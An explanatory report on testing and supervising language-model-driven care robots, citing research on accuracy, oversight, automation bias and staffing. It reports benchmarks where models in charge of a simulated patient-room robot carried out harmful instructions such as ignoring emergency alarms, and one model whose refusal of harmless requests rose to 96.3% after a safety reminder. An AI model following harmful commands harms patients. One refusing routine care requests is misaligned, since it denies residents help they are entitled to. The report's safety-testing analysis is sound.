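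Wrong decisions are the hardest of these hazards to assess when a robot uses a language model. A tester can check every command a keyword-based robot understands, but a robot with a language model accepts any sentence. Its response may also depend on what someone said earlier, so nobody can list all its behaviour in advance. Learned movement creates a similar problem, which is why AIREC's developers worry more about safety than about strength. Testers therefore have to try a sample of situations and estimate how often the robot would fail in the rest.

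*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports a test in which a robot received nine spoken instructions, ten times each. The robot succeeded in 84 of 90 trials with a language model and in 44 with a keyword system. The keyword system failed completely with indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", which the language model interpreted as requests to fetch something. The language model's few errors came from ambiguous phrasing.

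If those 90 trials were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate would probably be between 3% and 14%. But they covered only nine instructions, and residents will give many more. The researchers also counted a trial as a success if the robot carried out the expected action. A nurse would call it a failure if the robot brought a glass of water to a resident who can only have thickened drinks. Nurses can therefore improve a test by choosing the situations it covers and deciding what counts as success.

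A robot can pass every trial in a test and still be unreliable. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents a tool for testing robots controlled by language models and demonstrates it with 20 trials per task. A robot that fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 200 requests, testers would need about 600 trials in a row without a failure.

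Testers also need to know how the robot responds to harmful requests. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. On average, 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics, and rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Models refused plausible-sounding requests, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine, less often than openly destructive ones.

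The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Newer models, the latest of which came out in April 2026, were generally safer, so the overall average probably overstates the violation rate for a robot that uses one of today's best models. A maker might still choose an older open model because it is cheaper or can run without an internet connection.

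Two simple remedies did little to make the models safer. Models with additional medical training were not significantly safer than the models they were based on, and only seven of the 14 improved. Reminding the 17 least safe models to behave responsibly reduced their average violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%, but it also raised one medical model's refusal rate for harmless instructions from 7% to 96.3%. A robot that refuses routine requests, such as bringing a drink, is useless, so nurses would need a pass mark for unnecessary refusals as well as for harmful actions.

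Nakao and Takemoto used language models to write most of the instructions and judge the responses, although they checked 45 responses by hand. They tested only the models' plans and assumed the robot would carry them out correctly.

A model may be less safe when controlling a real robot than when answering in text. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites research by Sun and colleagues in which six models refused 72% of unsafe requests in text but only 18% in trials with a real robot. A care home should therefore not accept a manufacturer's text-only tests of a model as evidence that a robot using it is safe.

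Good results on one task may not carry over to another either. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, 13 of the 23 models that ranked in the top three on some robot benchmark were in the bottom half on another. When circumstances change, the models' memory fails mainly because they don't replace outdated information. A care robot might remember a resident's old prescription and miss the new one, so testers should include changes like this.

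Published research on care robots gives nurses little help in choosing tests. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, found that few studies systematically report how these robots fail or how carers should step in when a robot is uncertain. Many of the safety measures the paper describes are modest, such as telling the model not to give medical advice or limiting it to approved hospital information.

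A new language model can also invalidate earlier test results, so approval should apply only to the version tested. Retesting need not take long. In *Inspect Robots*, testing each additional model took three to eight hours once the evaluation was set up, though this covered only a few tasks, with 20 trials of each.

### Does professional involvement make robots safer?

Henry and Jane Evans and their therapist clearly improved Stretch for Henry, but there is much less evidence that involving professionals makes robots safer or more trusted. *Maximizing the Benefits of Participatory Design for Human–Robot Interaction Research* (2022) calls the approach promising and recommends more research. None of the design projects described here compared a robot developed with care professionals to a similar one developed without them.

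People's feedback may not be the only reason a robot improves over several rounds of design. Qiu and colleagues describe a robot in a geriatric day-care unit whose usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 as researchers refined it. The researchers also added a language model during that process, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from feedback.

There is better evidence that involving care workers uncovers problems. Koeszegi (2026) reports a 15-month project in Austrian nursing homes in which 24 care workers and 19 residents helped to develop software that writes care notes from recorded conversations. The software uses a language model in the same kind of setting as care robots, though it is not a robot itself. All its summaries contained something useful, but they also included inaccurate or irrelevant material. When the team used it in real care, they discovered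 requirements that earlier design stages had missed, even though care workers and residents had taken part in those stages. Expert advice and simulation may therefore miss problems that only appear on a real ward.

Professional involvement could also lead to overtrust. A maker might advertise that nurses helped design its robot when they had only chosen its voice. Edith's family could reasonably conclude that nurses had checked how often the robot makes mistakes.

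### Advice and the power to refuse

A nurse who can refuse to release a robot has much more influence than one who can only give advice. Suppose Maria tests a robot before it comes to Edith's home and finds that it waits two minutes before calling for help when a resident doesn't respond. If the maker is only consulting her, it can sell the robot anyway. But if the maker needs her approval, it has to shorten the delay and have her test the robot again before it can go into Edith's home.

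In the Stretch project, the therapist and the engineer both worked for Hello Robot, which makes the robot. They could change it quickly, but they were not independent of the company, and Olatunji and colleagues do not describe either of them having the power to block its release. Kim's framework goes further by requiring a team that includes nursing leaders to approve the robot before it enters a working ward. But Kim does not say whether the nursing leaders could block approval if the engineers and safety officers wanted to go ahead.

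The voting rule could greatly affect which robots are released. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse, an engineer and a safety officer each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a dangerous fault. If any one of them can refuse release, they stop the faulty robot about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If two have to object, they stop it only about 65% of the time. However, if each of them also wrongly objects to a good robot 10% of the time, individual vetoes hold up about 27% of good robots, compared with 3% under majority voting.

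The three would probably miss some of the same faults because they would be looking at the same test results. But a veto makes sense for a robot that lifts or feeds people, since a wrong refusal usually leads to another round of tests, while a wrong approval could injure someone. Majority voting may be enough for a robot that carries laundry.

Maria would also need time to test the robot, access to all its test results, and an employer who won't punish her for saying no. If the manager has already announced the robot's arrival and cut a shift to pay for it, Maria may sign despite her doubts. An outside reviewer would find it easier to refuse, but would know less about Edith.

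A family that buys a robot for a parent at home usually has nobody like Maria to test it first, so they depend on whoever at the manufacturer had the power to reject it.

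## Supervising a robot while it works

Even a robot that has passed its tests will make some mistakes with residents, so someone has to be able to catch those mistakes. A supervisor can approve each action before the robot takes it, watch the robot and step in when needed, operate it from a distance, or review its records afterwards.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three of these arrangements. People who approve each decision are "in the loop", people who monitor a system and handle exceptions are "on the loop", and people who set its objectives and review its overall performance are "over the loop". In teleoperation, the person makes the decisions instead of checking them.

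| Arrangement | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor decides | What the supervisor can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the robot proposes to do | Whether it goes ahead | Nothing has happened yet, so refusing is enough |
| Watching and stepping in | The robot's status, or its alerts | Whether to stop it, phone or visit | Whatever the robot has not finished |
| Teleoperation | The view from the robot's cameras | Each movement or command | Movements still under way, after any network delay |
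| Reviewing records | What the robot logged | Whether to change its tasks or withdraw it | Nothing that has happened, though a repeat is preventable |

### Approving each action

In ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), Brian Marquis's robot asks whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or no before it plays the video. This lets Brian refuse, but it is not professional supervision. He knows whether he feels like exercising, but a nurse would also want to know whether he is steady enough on his feet that day. The hospital delivery robot Moxi comes closer to requiring professional approval, since it makes no delivery until a nurse loads its drawer and sends it off.

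The intensive care nurses in Istanbul wanted a robot to ask them before it acted. Sengul and colleagues add that nurses should not be "merely" final approvers of what a machine proposes. One reason is that an approver sees only the robot's proposals. Maria can say no if a robot offers to walk Edith to therapy when Edith is dizzy, but reviewing proposals won't show her that the robot should have suggested calling a doctor.

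When the robot asks for approval also matters. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in drug development, lists badly placed approval points among the things that weaken human review. A lifting robot might ask Maria before it picks Edith up, then change its grip halfway without asking. But if it asked about every adjustment, Edith would be left suspended for a long time. People therefore tend to approve whole tasks and let the robot carry out the steps on its own.

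### Watching and stepping in

South Korean welfare services use Hyodol, a soft doll that looks like a small child, to monitor older people who live alone. It chats, sings and reminds its owner to eat and take medicine. About 14,500 of the dolls are in use, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes them as a first line of defence for care workers who cannot be with every client.

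The Hyodol doll sends an alert if it detects no movement for a while. Its owner can also call for help by holding its hand for more than three seconds, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*.

*The Robotic Multi-Care Network* (2024), a field study of the dolls, describes a web page where the manager of a welfare centre sees a list of users. Active users appear in green, disconnected dolls in grey, and people who need a check-up call in red. At least three people usually follow each user: the care worker who visits the home, the manager, and someone at the company that makes the doll. Relatives can also follow the user. If the care worker misses an alert, the manager may still notice it.

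Many red marks are false alarms. The doll's motion sensor is on its neck, so it can't detect anything when the doll is upside down or wrapped in clothes. Some of the fondest owners make or buy clothes for their dolls, which could cause more false alarms. But a red mark can also mean that someone has collapsed, so staff have to phone or visit to find out.

Staff can also step in only if they notice a problem in time. One man recorded a message on his doll saying that he wanted to die that day. Staff heard it the following day, phoned him and, when he did not answer, rushed to his home. They would have arrived a day late if he had been in danger, but he was out feeding the pigeons. A social worker thought he had used the doll to get their attention because he believed they were too busy to talk to him.

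Some care workers received alerts after working hours because they had not switched them off. Switching them off lets workers have their evenings free, but someone else then has to supervise the robot at night.

### Operating the robot from a distance

In care, teleoperation mostly means video calls through screens on wheels such as temi. Henry Evans, who steered the robot Stretch by moving his head, was an unusual operator because he was also the person receiving care.

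Makers of household humanoids use remote operators for much more. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. But DroneXL (2025) reported that every chore then needed a remote operator watching through the robot's cameras. A year later, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), NEO was on sale for $20,000 and still worked under an operator in a virtual reality headset.

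Other humanoids can do more alone but still need people. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, reports an experiment by the American company Figure AI in which a robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not part of its training. It completed about 56% of the tasks. A family with such a robot would have to finish the rest themselves or let a remote operator take over.

An opinion piece in The Robot Report describes a scenario in which operators control humanoid robots in eldercare facilities from miles away. As long as each robot needs its own operator, this would not reduce the number of workers needed. It could still help a care home that cannot find local staff for the night shift, if people elsewhere are willing to work it.

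The main privacy problem with teleoperation is that the operator has to see into the home. A robot that works on its own can process its camera images inside the house, but a remotely driven one has to send them out. According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*, 1X says operators need the owner's approval, see people only as blurred shapes, and must keep out of areas the owner has marked off limits.

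These limits make sense for housework but don't suit care well. An operator who sees Edith as a blur can't tell whether she is pale or wincing. If the bathroom is off limits, the robot can't help her wash. The owner also may not be the person on camera. If Edith's daughter bought the robot, she could approve a stranger's remote visit to her mother's bedroom.

*Beyond Companionship* (2025) raises the same problem for robotic pets that a relative could move or speak through from elsewhere. The older people in the study liked the idea, but the paper points out that this does not settle whether they consent, because a relative could also use the pet to monitor them. It calls for lights or sounds that show who is connected and whether a person is controlling the movement. These signals would help Edith now, but if she developed dementia, she might hear the announcement and a minute later think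 the robot itself was talking to her.

### Reviewing the records

Hyodol's makers and the welfare centres also check the dolls' records. The app shows how often each person interacts with the doll, and two company employees look for unusual patterns and phone the user if they find one. Users agree beforehand to share some recordings about their sleep, mood, meals and pain with their welfare workers, according to The Star.

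Records help supervisors notice slow changes. Someone who talks to the doll a little less each week may never trigger an alert, but the decline shows up over two months. Records offer little protection against a single dangerous act, because the supervisor reads about it afterwards. They also contain only what the robot could detect. A log may show that Edith took the cup at eight o'clock, but not that she put one of the tablets in her pocket.

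A care home can combine different supervision arrangements, and the choice for each task should depend largely on whether a mistake can still be corrected when the supervisor finds out about it. If a robot takes a blanket to the wrong room, the supervisor can learn of it from the evening log, but someone has to check a tablet before the resident swallows it.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

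The supervision time needed each hour is the number of robots, times the requests each makes per hour, times the minutes each request takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten robots each make three requests an hour and a nurse needs two minutes for each. Supervision then takes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 minutes, which leaves her no time for residents or for a robot that has gone wrong without asking for help.

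She would run into difficulty well before the tenth robot because several may need her at once. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives the average wait before she gets to each one:

| Robots | Share of the nurse's time | Average wait for a request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes |

The number of robots one person supervises should depend on how long each robot can safely wait for help, even if the supervisor's average workload looks manageable. A robot carrying a blanket can wait 18 minutes, but it is unsafe for a robot to hold a person halfway out of bed for that long.

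*Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long people spent intervening, though for a robot learning to handle objects in a laboratory. Its test-tube task involved 1,365 seconds of robot work and 42 seconds of human intervention. At that rate, ten robots would occupy one operator for about 31% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a task with a disk. These estimates are based on measurements of one robot at a time, so they do not show how long a robot would wait if several got stuck at once.

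Dividing the work can let people supervise more robots. *HELP* (2026) describes a training site where two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, resets them and flags any that need rescuing. The other stays at the controls and takes over remotely, which saves the time spent walking between machines. A care home could try something similar, with a care worker in the corridor and an operator elsewhere. But a care worker can't undo a resident's fall the way someone at a training site can reset the scene after a failure.

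*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also trained robots to decide when to ask for help, based on how well they were progressing and whether earlier help had worked. In simulation and in user studies, the robots explored their surroundings better while sending fewer alerts, and their operators had less work. Mistakes matter less in exploration than in care, however, and a care robot that asks less often is an improvement only if the requests it drops were unnecessary.

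The two minutes in the example may also be too few, because a nurse who turns from one robot to another has to work out what the second one is doing. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites research by Wong and Seet in which supervising more robots raised people's workload and could reduce their awareness of the situation. It also describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that sends people first to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. This order is sensible for a care home too, but the method assumes that a supervisor can switch between robots instantly and that the network causes no delay.

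### How many errors get through?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot makes ten errors in 1,000 actions. A supervisor who catches 70% of the errors lets three through. If she catches only 40%, six get through, so residents face twice as many errors from the same robot.

Now suppose the maker halves the robot's error rate to five wrong actions in 1,000. If the supervisor relaxes because the robot is so rarely wrong, and starts catching only 40% of its errors instead of 70%, three errors still get through, as before. The residents are no safer, even though the maker can truthfully advertise half as many errors.

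The share of a robot's errors that staff catch can overstate how well supervision works if it includes errors that a nurse finds in the evening log. A care home therefore needs to count how many errors its staff catch in time to prevent harm.

### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias is the best-studied reason. To measure it, researchers can ask people for their own judgement, show them the machine's output, and count how often they change a correct judgement to a wrong one. This method separates errors caused by the machine's output from errors people would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, traces the method to a review by Goddard and colleagues.

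Most of the recent figures come from clinical software, not robots. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

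Experience helped a lot, but even the experts got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison is with cases where the suggestions were correct. Correct suggestions may have helped the readers, so the comparison does not show how they would have done alone. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, partly fills this gap by showing that wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

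A care worker may catch a robot's errors more easily than a radiologist catches wrong suggestions about a mammogram. She can often see the error itself, such as a spoon heading for someone's cheek, whereas reading a mammogram takes years of training. But she could also be slower to doubt the robot if it rarely errs. In the main part of Dratsch's experiment, about one in three suggestions was wrong, and the radiologists still followed the wrong ones. A care worker whose robot errs once in 100 actions gets much less practice at doubting it.

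The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions from an AI system when each correction took extra effort. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. On a ward, the extra effort might be walking down the corridor to check a robot's report that a patient has eaten lunch.

Telling staff that the robot can be wrong may not do much to stop them from following its wrong advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* had participants judge whether patterns contained more dark or light cells. On the type of pattern for which the AI gave wrong advice, people erred 4% of the time without AI and 35% with it. A warning reduced this only to 32%. In the next phase, the warned group erred on 15% of such patterns and the unwarned group on 24%, so the warning may have helped more later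 on. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays also followed wrong advice after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Explanations from the machine are not a reliable remedy either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

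Even a supervisor who is prepared to doubt the robot will miss an error if she has stopped looking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work by Parasuraman and Riley showing that the vigilance needed for monitoring decays. This problem can get worse as robots make fewer errors. If a supervisor checks 50 actions an hour and 1% are wrong, she sees an error about every two hours. At 0.1%, she sees one about every 20 hours, so on most shifts she could look away without missing an error.

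Alarm fatigue has almost the opposite cause. The supervisor gets so many alerts that she stops taking them seriously. As an invented example, suppose a welfare centre has 100 dolls and each shows a false red mark once every ten days. Staff get about 300 false alarms a month. If there is also one real emergency, a worker who assumes that every red mark means a doll under a blanket will be right 300 times out of 301. At five minutes a call, checking them all takes 25 hours a month, and it can feel like a waste of time because almost every call finds nothing wrong.

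Makers' published accuracy figures do not measure this burden. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend also measuring false alarms per day, staff workload and the time to recover from a fault. A less sensitive doll would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect someone lying on the floor.

A heavy workload plausibly makes all this worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the evidence on time pressure and automation bias is mixed, and that the bias also appears in people who have only one task. Giving a supervisor more time would shorten the wait for each request, but she might still believe a wrong output.

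Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to recognise an error. One caregiver in Londoño's study feared this would happen to trainees who leave vital signs to a robot. There is little evidence for this so far. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that few studies mentioned loss of skill and none had systematically tracked it over time.

Some evidence suggests that expertise affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators supervised a robot in four scenarios. Expertise significantly affected when they intervened and where they sent the robot, although the scenario had a larger effect. Experts were also more consistent about where they sent it. Two homes with the same robot and written procedure could therefore supervise it quite differently.

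### Correcting errors without authority

Most of this research assumes that the supervisor is a professional with the authority to overrule the robot, but in a nursing home the person beside the robot is often a nursing assistant. *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* (Sucharitrak, 2026) reports that assistants provide up to 90% of direct care in US nursing homes. Sucharitrak, a nursing assistant, analysed 65 sources on AI and other digital technology in care, 33 of them empirical studies.

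Sucharitrak argues that assistants start these systems, feed them information and correct their mistakes, but have no say in their design and no authority to override their clinical conclusions. An assistant may use a powered transfer robot and respond to its fall-risk warnings without being able to change how either works. Sucharitrak calls her the "invisible human-in-the-loop", because oversight rules are written as if a capable person controls the machine. Assistants may also lack training. In a Swedish survey of assistant nurses, only 52.1% had training in the care technology they used.

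An assistant presumably has the authority to stop a transfer robot if a resident cries out. But suppose the robot keeps gripping one resident, Edith, too tightly. The assistant can stop it and reposition the arm by hand each time, but the robot will do the same thing the next day. She can't change or withdraw the robot, so her work is closer to repair than to supervision. If nobody records her corrections, the manager will see only that the robot completes all its transfers.

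The people who handle a machine can also affect how accurate it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Hyodol's sensor similarly depends on where people put the doll and what they dress it in. The maker needs these details, but assistants who know them have no obvious way to pass them on.

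The Korean care workers who look after Hyodol are in a similar position and are usually on temporary contracts. *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* found that the dolls added to their workload, since they had to manage the app, deal with breakdowns and find a new recipient when the previous one died. When a contract ends, a successor takes over the doll and may not know which red marks are usually false.

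Sucharitrak's argument is one researcher's interpretation, and few of the studies behind it looked at nursing assistants separately. Sucharitrak predicts that AI will reduce falls and pressure injuries only where enough trained staff are available to work with it, but nobody has tested this among nursing assistants. A mismatch between what assistants know and what they have the authority to do is still plausible, and a home could check for it by asking who corrected the robot last week and whether that person could have taken it out of service. An assistant may also fear being blamed for an error she had no power to prevent.

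### When is it safe to supervise less?

If a care home keeps approving every action its robot takes, the robot will save little work, so the home will eventually want to loosen supervision. Utah is testing a way to do this in stages with an AI system that prescribes acne treatment. The pilot involves no robot, but its stages correspond to some of the arrangements above. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that the system, made by Nolla Health, can issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

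A physician approves every prescription the system makes for its first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the system's decisions after it has made them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

If the physician found no serious errors among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That may be good enough for a skin cream, since a patient who gets a rash can stop using it, but a lifting robot that dropped one person in 200 would be far too dangerous.

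The physician would be slow to find a new problem from the weekly sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system treats 200 patients a week, that 1% of its decisions become wrong after an update, and that the physician checks one decision in ten. The system would make two wrong decisions a week, and the physician would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of checking at least one of them. Even if the physician recognised every error in the sample, the fault would go unnoticed for about five weeks on average.

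The physician might not recognise all of the system's wrong suggestions. In the mammography experiment, readers often agreed with suggestions that were wrong, so 100 approvals in a row may mean that the system is good or that the person checking it goes along with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's own first decision, the AI's result, the final decision and any overrides. The physician's agreement is much stronger evidence that the system is good if they decide before seeing its choice.

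*VITAL* treats human oversight as a safeguard that itself needs testing. A care home could test it by planting errors and counting how many the supervisor notices. It might log a fall that never happened, or put a wrong tablet in a cup that a second nurse will remove. The home would need to plant a fair number of errors, because a small test gives an imprecise result. If the supervisor caught 14 out of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere between about 46% and 88%. If she caught only a few, the robot's apparently clean record would be very weak evidence that it makes few errors, and the home should improve its supervision before reducing it.

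The home should also loosen supervision one task at a time. A thousand correct drink deliveries provide almost no evidence that the robot can be trusted with washing, and success with residents who can shout "stop" provides little evidence about those who can't. The home also needs a rule for tightening supervision again, for instance after a software update or a serious error, which it should choose before staff get used to the extra time. If it has already used the time saved to cut a shift, it may have nobody available to go back to approving each action.

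## Dividing care between robots and human caregivers

Many defences of care robots assume that the robot will fetch, lift or remind while human caregivers supply the judgement, conversation and personal trust it lacks. A care home that cuts a shift after buying a robot loses some of the caregivers this arrangement depends on.

Dividing care between robots and human caregivers works only if the robot saves staff more time than it takes and the care home spends the saved time on residents. Residents must also have at least as much human contact as before, which is difficult because some of the work robots take over is human contact.

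In an invented example, a robot takes over 30 minutes of work per resident per day, but staff spend 10 minutes per resident moving, cleaning and restarting it, so the net saving is 20 minutes. The table shows how each resident's daily time with staff would change.

| Share of the 20 minutes that goes to residents | Robot does laundry | Robot washes residents |
|---|---|---|
| All | +20 minutes | −10 minutes |
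| Half | +10 minutes | −20 minutes |
| None | No change | −30 minutes |

With the washing robot, residents lose ten minutes of contact even in the most generous home, because the care worker spends that time cleaning the machine. The remaining contact could still be better, since Edith might prefer 20 minutes of talking with Maria to 30 minutes of being washed by her. But if a home wants to increase human contact, it should start with robots for work that staff do away from residents.

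### Deliveries and nursing time

Hospital deliveries are mostly work of this kind, so they should be easy to hand to robots. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) tested this in a simulation based on 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Porters made deliveries on foot, with help from up to four robots. The porters also loaded and unloaded the robots, helped clean them and rescued them when they failed. The simulation put these jobs in the same queue as the porters' own deliveries.

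Two robots made the service slightly worse. The share of late or unfinished deliveries rose from 6.6% to 7.0%, and from 3.8% to 4.6% for urgent ones. For every 100 beds, the robots needed 56 minutes of porters' time a day. The porters' gaps of at least ten minutes between deliveries shrank by 11.5 minutes in total, not counting the time they spent helping the robots. Four robots needed up to 100 minutes of help.

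Siwek and Świetlicka assumed rather than measured how long each kind of help takes, so a hospital with quicker handovers might do better. They also invented the mix of urgent and routine items, because the Freiburg data did not include it. A later version of the simulation, which added the walk to each pickup, showed no consistent benefit from the robots either. In one scenario without robots, increasing the number of elevators from two to four cut late deliveries from 55% to 3%. A hospital with slow deliveries may therefore need to look at its elevators before buying a robot.

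Siwek and Świetlicka also warn against treating a porter's idle time as nursing time. A porter with a free half hour can't give a patient her medication. Robots could help nurses indirectly if reliable deliveries saved them from leaving the ward to fetch things, but someone would have to measure that on the ward.

### Staffing in Japanese nursing homes

The largest studies of staffing come from Japan, where some prefectures began subsidising robots for nursing homes in 2015. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used 2017 survey data from 857 homes. About 26% of them had a robot, most commonly a monitor that alerts staff when someone has fallen or left their bed.

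Homes that buy robots differ from other homes in ways that could also affect staffing. For example, they tend to be larger and are more likely to have a human resources manager. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies as an instrumental variable, since some prefectures planned to pay for many more robots per home than others did. If those plans were otherwise unrelated to staffing, any link between the subsidies and staffing should come from the robots.

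In a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff. The instrumental-variable estimates were much larger, at 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. They also suggested that robots made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. It would be surprising if a few bed monitors led a home to expand its workforce by a quarter. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a later study by the same group, also found that employment rose along with robot use. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, doubling a home's monitoring robots from the average of 7.7 was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people. This association doesn't show that the robots caused the increase, but it gives little reason to expect a jump of 28%.

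All the growth in the 2017 data was among non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they could not tell whether residents received more care. The average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them non-regular. If the 30 regular workers each worked 40 hours a week and the others 20, they would provide 1,440 hours of care a week. Replacing the 12 part-timers with 24 people working ten hours each would give the home 29% more care workers but no more hours of care, and residents would have twice as many part-timers to get to know.

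The title of a Stanford news article, Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, overstates the evidence. The 2017 study used results on staffing and retention to infer that quality had probably not suffered. The later study examined quality and found mixed results. Homes with more robots used fewer restraints and their residents had fewer pressure ulcers, but robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

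Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston conclude that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks. That shift would meet the second condition, that saved time goes to residents, and fewer pressure ulcers are consistent with it. But neither result shows how many minutes staff spent with each resident.

Other surveys suggest that monitors can also reduce contact. Eggleston and colleagues cite a government survey in which 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits are probably better for residents who are asleep, but those lying awake may miss them. Only 42% of the workers said the robots reduced their psychological burden. In the researchers' own survey of more than 700 managers, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved workers' mental stress. The questions differed, but homes should ask workers themselves whether a robot helps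 them.

### Three robots in one care home

Observing staff at work can reveal things that these surveys miss. Wright and Danely's *Relatives and Robots* discusses the seven months that the anthropologist James Wright spent in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura. He observed the home before, during and after its trials of a lifting robot called Hug, the robot seal PARO and the humanoid Pepper.

The care workers rejected Hug more firmly than either of the other robots, even though more than 80% of them had back pain. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage". In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, Hundt (2024) adds that staff had to move Hug into place before every transfer and that it blocked the corridors. Using Hug also left less room for the joking and gossip that usually accompanied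 transfers.

Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*, reports that a resident who needs lifting needs it eight times a day. If fetching and parking the lifting robot Hug took two minutes each time, staff would spend an extra 160 minutes a day on ten such residents. To justify that time, Hug would have to make the lifts themselves much faster or prevent enough back injuries.

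Wright found that staff also had to clean, store, update and carry the robots. This manual work replaced some of the skilled work of talking to residents and building relationships with them, and staff and residents grew more distant. According to Marshall, the robots were of little use to residents unless staff took part. The robots took up more staff time than they saved, so Sakura did not meet even the first condition.

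The staff were not against technology in general. They kept their records on tablets, and the home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners for the floors, which nobody wanted to clean. This fits the table above, since cleaning floors involves little contact with residents.

Wright studied one home, and his fieldwork ended in 2020, so we can't tell how common these problems are or whether newer robots cause them. The kind of robot may explain much of the difference between his results and those of Eggleston and colleagues. A bed monitor stays in place and sends alerts, whereas Hug needs someone to push it down the corridor.

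### PARO with and without a facilitator

If a robot is useful only when a staff member runs the session, it may improve care without saving staff any time. PARO is the best robot for studying this because researchers have tested it with and without a facilitator.

A large cluster-randomised trial in Australia by Moyle and colleagues assigned whole care homes to one of three treatments. Residents with dementia spent 15 minutes with PARO, a robotic seal, on three afternoons a week for ten weeks, spent the same time with a plush toy, or received usual care. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Moyle's team as having little caregiver involvement. The paper also reports that residents with the seal were more engaged and less agitated whether it was switched on or off. Some of the benefit may therefore come from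 holding a soft toy, which is much cheaper than a robot.

The Australian team also recorded residents' movements with armbands. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists daytime recordings for 175 residents and nighttime recordings for 280. Step counts fell more with PARO during both day and night. Fewer steps at night probably mean better rest, but fewer steps during the day could mean that a resident is calmer or getting less exercise.

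Inoue and colleagues tested PARO with almost no help from staff. They randomly assigned six Japanese group homes to hold one-hour sessions once or three times a week for a month. Staff put PARO on a table in the common room, announced it and put it away afterwards. They helped residents reach it and stepped in if one person kept it to themselves, but otherwise left residents alone with it.

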